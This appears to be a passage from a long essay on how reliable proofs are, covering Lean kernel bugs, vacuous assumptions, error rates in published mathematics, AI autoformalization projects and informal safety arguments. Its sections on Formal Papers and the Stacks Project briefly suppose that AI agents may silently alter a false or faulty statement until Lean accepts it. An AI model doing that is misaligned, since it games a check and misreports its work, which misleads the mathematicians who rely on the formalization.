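Paulson also doubts the value of proof terms, the complete records of derivations that Lean keeps. HOL Light and Isabelle can do without them because they treat "theorem" as a kind of data that only the kernel can create. Proof terms use a lot of memory, and their main attraction is that a second program can check them. On 30 July Paulson wrote that he knew of no soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel and been caught by an independent checker.

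Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had found. Both accounts can be right. Selsam found the mistakes by looking for them. Nanoda would have stopped anyone who tried to use them, but no one had yet relied on it to expose a false theorem that people believed.

A second checker protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate exploits. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their failures are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not for a proof designed to exploit one bug in each checker, as the Collatz file was.

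*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) cites Michael Rubinstein's thorough check of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein ran Lean's kernel again on all 175,187 modules, then ran nanoda, a separate checker, on 1,484,729 declarations. Neither run found an error. Rerunning Lean's kernel shows whether any declaration entered the proof without the usual check, while nanoda protects against faults in that kernel.

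### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. Candle is a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked proof that every theorem it produces is true in HOL's logic. The proof covers the machine code that runs as well as the algorithm. Paulson calls Candle "the ultimate" choice. Kumar, who published the false Collatz disproof, is one of its developers.

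Lean followed in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the kernel that checked all of Mathlib. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz file. The extra assurance does not reduce speed, since con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

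The proof about con-leche doesn't cover the compiler that turns it into a running program, or the runtime, the supporting code for tasks such as managing memory and handling large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche from Lean into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so if one version accepted a false proof, the other would probably reject it.

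DeMillo and Lipton think such measures only move the problem. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticizing and using it, and that formal verification cannot replace this process. They now add that anyone who trusts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They also warn that a single false lemma in a shared library would let people prove anything.

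They are right that the chain of trust has no end. For instance, con-leche's consistency proof relies on the official Lean kernel to check it. But de Moura traced nanoda's failure in July to two unrelated bugs, not the "shared architectural blind spots" they blame, and this strengthens the case for using several checkers. A formal library is also easier to recover than a printed literature. After a checker is repaired, the library's maintainers can run every proof again, and any that relied on the bug will fail, whereas nobody could do this for the papers that used Baker's theorem.

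De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and says that the current method of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not scale to that size.

### Results that bypass the kernel

Even a correct kernel can't catch errors in steps it doesn't check. Lean's `native_decide` command runs a compiled program and accepts the answer without a kernel check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) used it to determine how many multiplications are needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with $1 + 1 = 0$. The compiled programs ran between 100 and 1,000 times faster than the kernel would have, but the computation still took about 478,000 processor hours.

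Using compiled programs enlarged the trusted base, which now included Lean's compiler, its runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. Lean found the compiled programs by name, without checking that they matched the current definitions. The researchers compiled a toy program, changed its definition and obtained a proof of `False` that Lean accepted. They then produced a second proof of their main result in which the kernel evaluates every step. The Kepler project had faced the same trade-off when its Isabelle proofs ran compiled code that HOL Light would not allow.

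Lean's display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with the blue marks that indicate Lean has checked it. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Paulson gives the example of a paper in which every theorem assumed "for all $z$, $z$ is not 0". The authors presumably wanted to exclude zero, perhaps because they were dividing by $z$. A correct way to do this is

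$$\text{for all } z,\ \text{if } z \neq 0 \text{ then } z \cdot \tfrac{1}{z} = 1.$$

At $z = 2$ this gives $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$, and at $z = 0$ it claims nothing. Moving the "if" changes the meaning completely:

$$\text{if } z \neq 0 \text{ for all } z,\ \text{then } z \cdot \tfrac{1}{z} = 1 \text{ for all } z.$$

The condition now is that zero does not exist. It is false, so the theorem applies to nothing, and any conclusion could replace the one about $1/z$. Lean accepts this, for example:

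```lean
theorem anything (h : ∀ z : Nat, z ≠ 0) : 1 = 2 :=
  False.elim (h 0 rfl)
```

Applying the assumption `h` to 0 gives $0 \neq 0$. Lean's `rfl` proves $0 = 0$, and the contradiction yields $1 = 2$. The kernel is working correctly, because $1 = 2$ follows from the assumption. Listing the axioms used would not expose the problem, since the bad assumption is part of the theorem, not an axiom.

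A theorem is vacuous if its assumptions can never all be true at once. Vacuous theorems are harder to spot when each assumption is reasonable and only the combination is impossible. For example, a theorem that assumes $a < b$ and $b < a + 1$ makes sense for real numbers, such as $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, but is vacuous for whole numbers, because no whole number lies between $a$ and $a + 1$. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an audit of the Lean problem sets used to test AI systems found hundreds of defects, including vacuous statements, missing assumptions and variables that ranged over the wrong kind of number.

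The best defence against contradictory assumptions is to produce an example that satisfies all of them. Anyone who had tried this with Paulson's paper would have failed at once. The example files in the Liquid Tensor Experiment served a similar purpose for definitions.

### Which wrong statements get through

A proof attempt exposes some wrong statements but not others. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces is $V - E + F = 2$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on which solids the formula covers, and DeMillo and Lipton use this history to argue that definitions need human debate.

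Misstatements that survive a machine-checked proof mostly make the theorem easier to prove. Suppose someone formalizes Euler's formula for polyhedra. If the definition of a polyhedron includes the hollow cube, the statement is false and the proof will fail. If the definition covers only pyramids, the proof will succeed, but the theorem will be much weaker than its name suggests.

Errors in a formal statement can go unnoticed when the statement and its definitions are too long to check by reading. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that the definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and that he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

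Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If someone had defined the Monster wrongly, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the formal list, so the statement would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The argument is weaker when a definition is too broad. If one of the infinite families on the formal list accidentally included every simple group above a certain size, the theorem would be far easier to prove and would leave most of the classification unproved.

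### Where verified systems fail in practice

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). A distributed system is a group of computers that work together over a network and must keep their data consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. All three systems had machine-checked proofs that their methods for doing this were correct.

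By reading the code and testing it, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. None was in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | model matches reality |
| Specifications | 3 | statement means what people intend |
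| Verification tools | 2 | checker is sound |

The connecting code fails because a proof has to treat operations like "send this message" or "save this record" as simple steps and assume how they behave. In a model, a message can be a list of any length, but real networks limit the size of a packet. A model may also assume that a server can read back whatever it saved before a crash, which is true only if the unproved code writes to the disk in the right order. CompCert's description of PowerPC had the same kind of flaw because it omitted the limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

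Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Ordinary testing therefore works well on the part that the proofs leave out, and testers can use the proofs to decide where to look.

Fuzzing a verified version of zlib similarly exposed two bugs, as Gopinathan describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on the blog kirancodes. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

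In verified software, errors come most often from the model of the machine, usually where proved code meets unproved code. The defects in seL4 and CompCert fit this pattern, though three research systems and a few well-studied programs are a small sample. Pure mathematics has no machine to model, and its weakest point is the formal statement. The evidence for this is less direct, because an audit of problem sets and a search for kernel bugs measure different things. But authors can write a vacuous assumption without noticing, whereas people find soundness bugs mostly by looking for them.

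## How often published proofs are wrong

None of the projects described so far measured how often an ordinary published proof is wrong. Their teams picked famous theorems, important programs, or papers they needed for something else. To estimate a rate, someone has to check every paper in a set chosen without regard to whether the papers were right, and few people have done anything like this.

### Bergman's reviews

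The best-known figure comes from George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California at Berkeley. He reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and read them closely enough to find errors in many of them. *Errors in Proofs* (Lamport, 2019) explains how the figure was derived from these reviews.

For a 1993 paper, Lamport went through the 51 reviews that Bergman had written by then and judged that 17 of the reviewed papers, a third, contained an error. He counted as an error any incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This excludes misprints and true claims that lack an argument, so the figure is roughly the share of papers with at least one false lemma or theorem.

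Only 8 of the 17 reviews reported a false theorem. Lamport had said in a few talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, and he wrote the 2019 note to correct this to "incorrect proofs or theorems".

By then Bergman had written 84 reviews, and Lamport classified them all:

| Reviews | Papers with an error | 95% interval | Papers with a wrong result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
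| First 51 | 17 (33%) | 22–47% | 8 (16%) | 8–28% |
| Later 33 | 11 (33%) | 20–50% | 3 (9%) | 3–24% |
| All 84 | 28 (33%) | 24–44% | 11 (13%) | 7–22% |

The intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method, show which true rates fit the counts reasonably well if the papers are a random sample from a much larger literature. The papers were not chosen randomly, and all of them were in ring theory, Bergman's own area. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to be very different, but he has no data on them. The count also includes only errors that Bergman noticed, so it is probably too low for these 84 papers.

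Lamport had to judge what each author believed. He counted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and takes some comfort in having reached the same total. But the second time he could not decide about one review and counted it as error-free to match the old total, so the agreement is a little weaker than it looks. He also found that two of the error-free papers only corrected mistakes Bergman had reported earlier and should not have been in the set. Without them, 17 of 49 papers (35%) had errors.

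Two of the first eight wrong results were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. So errors had spread between papers even within a set of 51.

Bernstein's list of proof errors contains one other figure of this kind, but it is vague. In October 2026 Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reported an error in the proof of a theorem from a 2023 paper and alluded to errors in four other papers, out of "a few dozen". If that means 36, five papers with errors is a rate of 14%.

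### Counting errors with a language model

A language model can read far more papers than Bergman could. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses automated analysis and human validation to count objective mistakes in published AI papers. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives figures from what appears to be the same study. The system, built on GPT-5, found an average of 4.7 errors per paper and flagged at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Errors in mathematics and formulas, which range from miswritten equations to false assumptions in proofs, made up 54% of the total.

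The 99.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds. If errors were spread randomly across papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, $1 - e^{-4.7}$, or about 99.1%, of papers would have at least one. The percentage therefore adds almost nothing to the average, and neither figure distinguishes a slip from a false theorem.

程 also reports that 30.8% of the papers from NeurIPS and 23.8% of those from ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences, had at least one serious error that might affect how readers interpret the results. The similarity to Bergman's figure of one third is probably a coincidence, because many AI papers report experiments and the serious errors may not be in proofs.

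### Formal Papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind published *Formal Papers*, an online collection of mathematics and computer science papers that AI, mostly the company's model Gemini 4, had rewritten in Lean. Nobody had approached this scale of autoformalization (formalization by an AI system) before.

Google DeepMind published no announcement of its collection of formalized papers, so the available counts come from outsiders. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) cites a count of 27,939 papers by Vibe Math Lab, which surveyed the collection on 5 December. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a report by miho on a Czech technology site, gives 25,031. Most of the papers come from arXiv, a server where researchers post their work, often before peer review. Noles (2026), in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers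 into code*, reports that 94% date from 2020 or later. The collection also has places for older work, including work from before 1500, but 19 of its 42 repositories so far contain only a licence and a description.

How Google DeepMind chose the papers is unclear, and so is the number of papers that the system tried and abandoned.

Of the 27,939 papers, 1,109 (4.0%) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". For these, the system reports that the Lean version it wrote of an important statement is false. Noles gives the share as 2.1% in mathematics and 5.9% in computer science, which implies about 300 and 800 papers respectively. Computer science conferences review papers to a deadline, which may explain part of the difference, but Gemini may also translate papers in one subject better than in the other. According to miho, about another 75% of the papers have milder remarks, such as differences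 in wording.

These categories do not match slips, gaps, false lemmas and false theorems. A refuted "key result" may be a false theorem, a false lemma, or a true statement that Gemini mistranslated.

新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) describes a paper on Bayesian learning whose proofs assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, always reaches a smallest value. But a function such as $e^{-x}$ has no smallest value, since it gets arbitrarily close to 0 as $x$ grows but never equals 0. Scholze had run into the same difficulty with quotient norms. The assumption affected several theorems in the paper, and Gemini added the missing condition and proved the corrected versions. If the objection is right, the original theorems were false as stated but true with an extra condition, like $n - 1 + 1 = n$ for Lean's natural numbers, which fails only at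 $n = 0$.

Other reported errors are harder to repair. miho describes a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* about long-run averages. According to the paper, certain averages approach 1, but Gemini constructed a case in which their real part stays at one half. Gemini proposed a different argument for that part of the paper but also reported several other problems it could not fix. In a paper at ICALP 2026, a refereed computer science conference, the authors added a rule to a system of proof rules and claimed this made the system more powerful. According to Gemini, the new rule already follows from the old ones. Three claims in that paper are in doubt, and Gemini offered no repair.

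The milder remarks can also include real errors. The computer scientist Noam Zeilberger found one of his papers, from 2018, in the collection. The formalization had turned up a faulty step in the proof of one lemma and an easy fix, and Zeilberger agreed with it. The lemma is true, so the fault is a gap. Both the mistake and the correct reasoning were obvious to him once he looked. He suspects the referees read the passage a bit too quickly because they believed the lemma. He is sure he would have caught the mistake if he had formalized the results from the start, as he and two colleagues did in later work.

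Finding one error in a paper does not show whether the rest is sound. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a counterexample to a lemma from a stranger who may have been using AI. The lemma was false, but the theorem did not need it. The paper also misdescribed a definition that all the later results rely on, an error that both the stranger and the referee missed. The mathematician believes this problem is fixable, though fiddly.

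### What the 4% measures

The 4% includes mistaken objections. An author may have relied on a convention that specialists know, or Gemini may have misread the text or used an old version of it. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers. 新智元 reports that, according to the records, AI agents reviewed the work and the original authors have not yet been contacted. Zeilberger's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the entries that nobody has examined.

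The 4% also leaves out errors that Gemini missed. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks called autoformalization. One starts from a theorem already stated correctly in Lean and succeeds if the system finds any proof that Lean accepts. The other requires a faithful translation of a whole text, including its definitions and arguments. Formal Papers can reveal errors in the originals only if its translations are faithful, but Lean can test only whether the code compiles. An AI system can change the meaning of a faulty step until it compiles, leaving no sign of the original error.

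Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. Their theorem is about the general problem, so it doesn't provide an error rate for ordinary papers. They also present mistranslations by AI systems, which are more relevant here.

Some proofs in Formal Papers are conditional as well. Where Lean's library lacks a known result that a paper cites, the collection adds it as an axiom, called a "megatheorem". Radar Digital notes that each paper's record lists these axioms, so a reader can see what a proof depends on. If a cited result is false, or Gemini stated it wrongly, the proof that uses it does not establish its conclusion.

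The share of mathematics papers with a refuted key result, 2.1%, is far below the 13% of Bergman's papers with a wrong result, and removing the mistaken objections would lower it further. This gap does not show that mathematicians have become more careful. It may exist because the papers come from different fields, because Gemini could not finish some papers, or because it added hypotheses without saying so. Bergman may also have reported wrong results that Gemini would not class as "key".

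### The Stacks Project

Most of the texts in these projects stopped changing when a journal printed them, but the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, has been corrected publicly for two decades. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and hundreds of mathematicians have since contributed proofs and improvements. Its rules require a proof for every theorem and an explicit statement of every assumption, and each step cites the earlier results it uses. It is therefore a good test of whether such correction can remove the errors from a long text.

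Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (4 November 2026) announces a formal version of all of the text's roughly 7,500 pages, in about 16 million lines. Axiom does not appear to have published a count of the errors it found, although a week earlier it had singled out 34 deviations in the classification of finite simple groups.

The Stacks Project may contain errors that Axiom's *Stacks Project in Lean* has not revealed. The Lean library has two parts. A person has checked the code in StacksCore against the original text. AI agents wrote the code in StacksFrontier, which has not yet had that review. Lean has checked every proof in both parts, so no false statement from the Stacks Project can have entered the library unchanged. But the agents may have altered a false statement to make it provable, and nobody has systematically checked StacksFrontier for such changes.

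Errors in the Stacks Project would be fairly easy to count, because every definition, lemma and theorem has a permanent four-character tag that the Lean code also uses. Reviewers could divide the number of tagged statements that needed an extra hypothesis or a different conclusion by the number they had reviewed. This would give a better estimate than any of those above, though only for one unusually careful text.

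### The projects compared

| Project | Length of source | Defects, and who counted them | Most serious kind | Did the conclusion survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | about 300 pages, plus code | Hales and colleagues list about 45 errata | gap, possibly a false lemma | yes, through a revised proof |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | part of a set of lecture notes | no count | probably a gap | yes |
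| Roby's theorem on divided powers | one paper | Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández describe one main error | false lemma | yes |
| Quantum prisoner's dilemma | one letter | Bordg and He report one | false theorem | no, but the letter's better-known result did |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 pages | Axiom singles out 34 deviations | false lemma | yes |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 pages | no count | unknown | Lean accepts the formal version |
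| Formal Papers | 27,939 papers | Gemini reports refuted key results in 1,109 | false theorem, if the reports are right | mostly unconfirmed |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, plus a design and a specification | Heiser counts about 460 bugs | security holes | only after the team changed the kernel |
| CompCert | about 5,900 lines of compiler code in 2009 | no count from the proof; Yang and colleagues found 6 miscompilation bugs in an unproved part | wrong code | yes, for the proved part |

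The numbers in the third column measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the projects. For example, Bernstein describes the 34 deviations as counterexamples to more than 30 published claims, but according to press accounts, some of them are slips.

The last column overstates how reliable published proofs are, because of how people choose and report projects. A team about to spend 20 work-years on a formal proof will pick a theorem it is sure of. Famous theorems have also had many more readers than the papers Bergman reviewed.

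Failed formalization projects seldom leave a record. Suppose 20 teams each try to formalize a different theorem, and two get stuck because their theorems are false. Getting stuck doesn't prove that the mathematics is wrong, so those two teams may blame their own inexperience and give up. If the other 18 publish, every published project will have confirmed its theorem.

Authors also rewrite a proof before they check it, as Hales did with the Kepler proof, so some errors in the printed version never reach the computer.

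The individual papers people cite are biased in the other direction. Mathematicians remember the quantum letter and Roby's lemma because something was wrong with them, and nobody tells a mailing list when a minor paper is formalized in Isabelle without trouble. Bergman reviewed papers because they had appeared in print, so his sample avoids most of these problems. It is small and narrow, but it is still the best guide to how often an ordinary paper is wrong.

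### Does the mathematical community find the errors that matter?

If 13% of papers contain a wrong result, mathematics should be in worse shape than it is. If a theorem depends on results from five other papers, and each result has an independent 13% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is $0.87^5$, or about 50%. Mathematicians do not see half their theorems fail, so something must make the results they rely on more reliable than this calculation suggests.

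In 1979 DeMillo and Lipton, with Alan Perlis, attributed confidence in theorems to the social process of reading and using them. DeMillo and Lipton now describe the mathematical community as a filter that depends on scarce human attention. On this view a newly published paper is only a candidate, so Lamport's statistic measures papers before the community has filtered them. The theorems people build on are the ones that have passed the filter.

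The formalization projects provide good evidence that a theorem can be true even when its published proof is flawed. Shchur's proof of the Morse lemma had a gap, and Roby's proof and Walter's paper on unbalanced groups each had a false lemma, but the theorems were all true. The calculation with five papers is wrong because authors do not cite results at random, but prefer ones that others have taught, tested on examples and proved in several ways.

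Voevodsky and Bernstein are much less confident that wrong proofs get caught. Voevodsky saw people use a false lemma for years because they trusted its author. Bernstein objects that Wikipedia's list of wrong proofs consists mainly of old examples, which can give the impression that the problem has gone away. His own list has many recent ones. In January 2025 Daniel Litt described trying to prove a conjecture and running into one wrong recent paper after another.

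Errors also get past the most selective journals. In 1999 the *Annals of Mathematics* published a theorem by Semyon Alesker, who retracted it in 2007, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true". *Inventiones Mathematicae* published a theorem in 2005 that Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted in 2009. DeMillo and Lipton could reply that in both cases the authors withdrew the result without using a proof assistant.

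In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem that a certain obstruction to taking limits vanishes in a broad class of algebraic settings. In 2002 Amnon Neeman outlined a counterexample, which showed that the theorem was false as stated. He said that many people had known and used it in the 41 years since its publication.

Bernstein's list does not show how common such cases are. It gives no total number of papers to compare them with, and it includes only errors that someone caught.

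Buzzard partly agrees with both sides. He distrusts printed proofs enough to want computers to check them, and he publicized the error in Roby's paper. But he was confident that crystalline cohomology would survive the error because experts had used it for decades, which is the kind of evidence DeMillo and Lipton have in mind.

People disagree most when they don't say whether they mean a conclusion or its proof. Heavy use is a good test of a conclusion, with exceptions like Roos's theorem, but a poor test of its proof. Most papers also get little use. If attention is as scarce as DeMillo and Lipton say, much of the literature never gets the scrutiny they describe, and the error rate in those papers is something like Bergman's.

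### Chow's question

When the mailing list on the foundations of mathematics first discussed whether formalization had ever exposed a real flaw in a proof, Chow (2014), in *formal proofs /query*, was "pretty sure" that the short answer was no. But he thought the question concealed a long list of conditions. As he spelled it out, a positive answer would need all of the following:

- The theorem is a major one, and people first proved it without any help from machines.
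- Many mathematicians scrutinized the proof and accepted it with extremely high confidence.
- Only then did someone set out to formalize it, and this exposed a major error.
- Nobody could fix the error, so the problem was wide open again for a substantial time.

Chow thought he would probably have heard if all this had happened. Weaker versions had already occurred, such as a formalizer finding a slight gap and easily fixing it. He also knew of an example in the other direction. Edward Nelson claimed to have proved that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent and to have verified the proof with a proof assistant, but other mathematicians found the mistake by conventional means.

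Twelve years later the answer still seems to be no, but the classification of finite simple groups has come close. It meets every condition except the last, because Axiom quickly found a way around Walter's false lemma.

Each of the other candidates fails an earlier condition. The original Kepler proof relied on computers, and its referees never fully certified it. Hardly anyone had read Scholze's proof closely. The claim about the quantum miracle move was false and could not be repaired as stated, but it was not a major theorem. Baker's theorem became an open question again, but it was Duval who found the flaw, not a proof assistant.

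A record of no failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because few theorems meet Chow's first two conditions and have also been checked with a proof assistant. Even 30 such theorems without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. If each had a 9.5% chance of being irreparably wrong, the chance of seeing no failures would still be $0.905^{30}$, or about 5%.

AI has made formalization easy enough to raise that number quickly. Formal Papers will not raise it, because most of its papers are recent and few mathematicians have scrutinized them. Even if several hundred key results in those papers are confirmed to be false, Chow's answer will still be no, because his conditions include only the theorems that mathematicians have checked most carefully.

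## What this implies for informal safety arguments

People rely on long prose arguments when they decide whether a reactor, an aircraft or an AI system is safe to use. Reviewers check these arguments by reading them, as referees check proofs. Flawed proofs by careful mathematicians have passed this kind of review, so a safety argument that passes it may be flawed too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

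Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to make this allowance. When a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, the figure assumes that the report's own reasoning is right. The overall risk is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}),$$

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that matters, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if there were one. Then

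$$0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.000051,$$

or about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times the stated figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the report had put the risk at one in a billion, the total would still be about 5 in 100,000, so past a certain point a smaller stated figure makes no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has an extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the underlying physics is far larger than that.

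If a flawed report puts a risk at one in a million, correcting it is more likely to raise the figure than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. With a stated risk of 10%, the correction is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In one of their examples, they revise a stated risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that this revision is wrong and the original figure is right, the estimate is still about one in ten million.

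Both new inputs are hard to estimate. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start from retractions in biomedical journals. About 6 papers in 100,000 were retracted, but one statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound because a badly flawed paper may never be retracted. They have no comparable data on the risk of harm if the argument is flawed, and say "we really have very little idea" what value to use.

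### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists considered whether it could produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of the same. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The bound relies on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout space. If those collisions produced dangerous clumps, stars would absorb them and explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often such clumps can form.

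The analysis takes about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case built on cosmic rays. Earth's survival so far is weak evidence that cosmic-ray collisions are harmless, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, all observers live on planets that have survived. After correcting for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom got an upper limit on the risk of one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure.

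As with most of the flawed proofs in earlier sections, the conclusion survived. But mathematicians can test a theorem on examples, while RHIC's years of safe operation provide little evidence about this particular risk, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom gave.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or the calculations may be wrong:

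$$P(\text{sound}) = P(\text{theory adequate}) \times P(\text{model adequate} \mid \text{theory adequate}) \times P(\text{calculations correct}).$$

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

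The best protection against an error in a safety argument is a second argument that does not share its weaknesses. The 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any black hole would evaporate at once. The second was that a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago. The third was that, even if the first two arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that a black hole would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

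Ord and colleagues admired this structure but wanted more work done before the collider started. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, out of a world population of 6.5 billion, and the combined argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. The 0.15% depends on the accepted number of deaths and the chance of a flaw, both of which they chose for illustration.

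### Using error rates from mathematics

Mathematics seems to offer estimates for both missing inputs: the chance of a flaw, and the chance that the conclusion is wrong when there is one. Of the 84 papers that George Bergman reviewed, 28 (33%) had an error, and 11 of those 28 (39%) had a wrong result.

The 39% cannot go into the formula, because it is the chance that a claim is false, and the formula uses the chance of harm. If a risk claimed to be below one in a million is actually two in a million, the claim is false, but the error would hardly change anyone's decision.

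It would also be a mistake to replace the 5% in the example above with the 33%, because the 5% covers only flaws that matter. Doing so while keeping the 1 in 1,000 raises the total to about 33 in 100,000, but this assumes that every false lemma is dangerous. If 5 of the 33 percentage points are dangerous flaws and the other 28 are harmless, the average risk given a flaw is only about 15 in 100,000, and the total is 5 in 100,000 again. An error rate is useful here only together with an estimate of how much the errors matter.

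Safety arguments probably contain more errors than published proofs do. Of the three parts that can fail (theory, model and calculation), a proof in pure mathematics is exposed mainly to the third, as errors in its reasoning. A safety argument can also fail because its theory or its model of the world is wrong. Its terms are often vaguer than a mathematician's, it usually has fewer independent readers, and nobody can check it with a proof assistant.

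The case for optimism is that theorems usually turn out to be true even when their proofs are flawed. This is a good reason to trust the conclusions of informal safety arguments only if those conclusions hold up despite flaws for the same reasons that theorems do.

Mathematicians often have strong evidence for a theorem before anyone proves it. For centuries, they looked for packings denser than the cannonball pyramid and found none. Operating experience can provide similar evidence for safety, but supporting a claim of very low risk takes a lot of experience. After $n$ trials with no accident, an accident rate as high as about $3/n$ is still consistent with the data at the usual 95% level. Supporting a claim that the risk is at most one in a million per flight therefore takes about three million accident-free flights. Airlines can collect that much data, but a company that replaces its AI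 models every few months cannot do so for each model.

Mathematicians can also check theorems against one another. If crystalline cohomology had been wrong, people using it would have got answers that disagreed with those from other methods. A wrong safety claim, however, may not conflict with any other evidence until an accident happens.

Unlike a theorem, a safety claim is about a particular system in a particular use, and it can become false when someone changes the fuel, the route or the software.

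Engineers have one advantage over mathematicians, which is safety margin. A bridge that can carry three times its expected load will survive a 20% error in the calculations, just as Scholze's proof survived some lost constants. Margin lowers the probability of harm when the safety argument is flawed, which is the input Ord and colleagues found hardest to estimate. It helps less against an adversary, who looks for places where the margin is missing.

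### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptographers publish safety arguments that are much closer to mathematics. A security proof typically shows that anyone who could break an encryption method could also break a simpler component that experts trust. The terms are exact and referees read the proofs, but the conclusion has to hold against people trying to make it fail.

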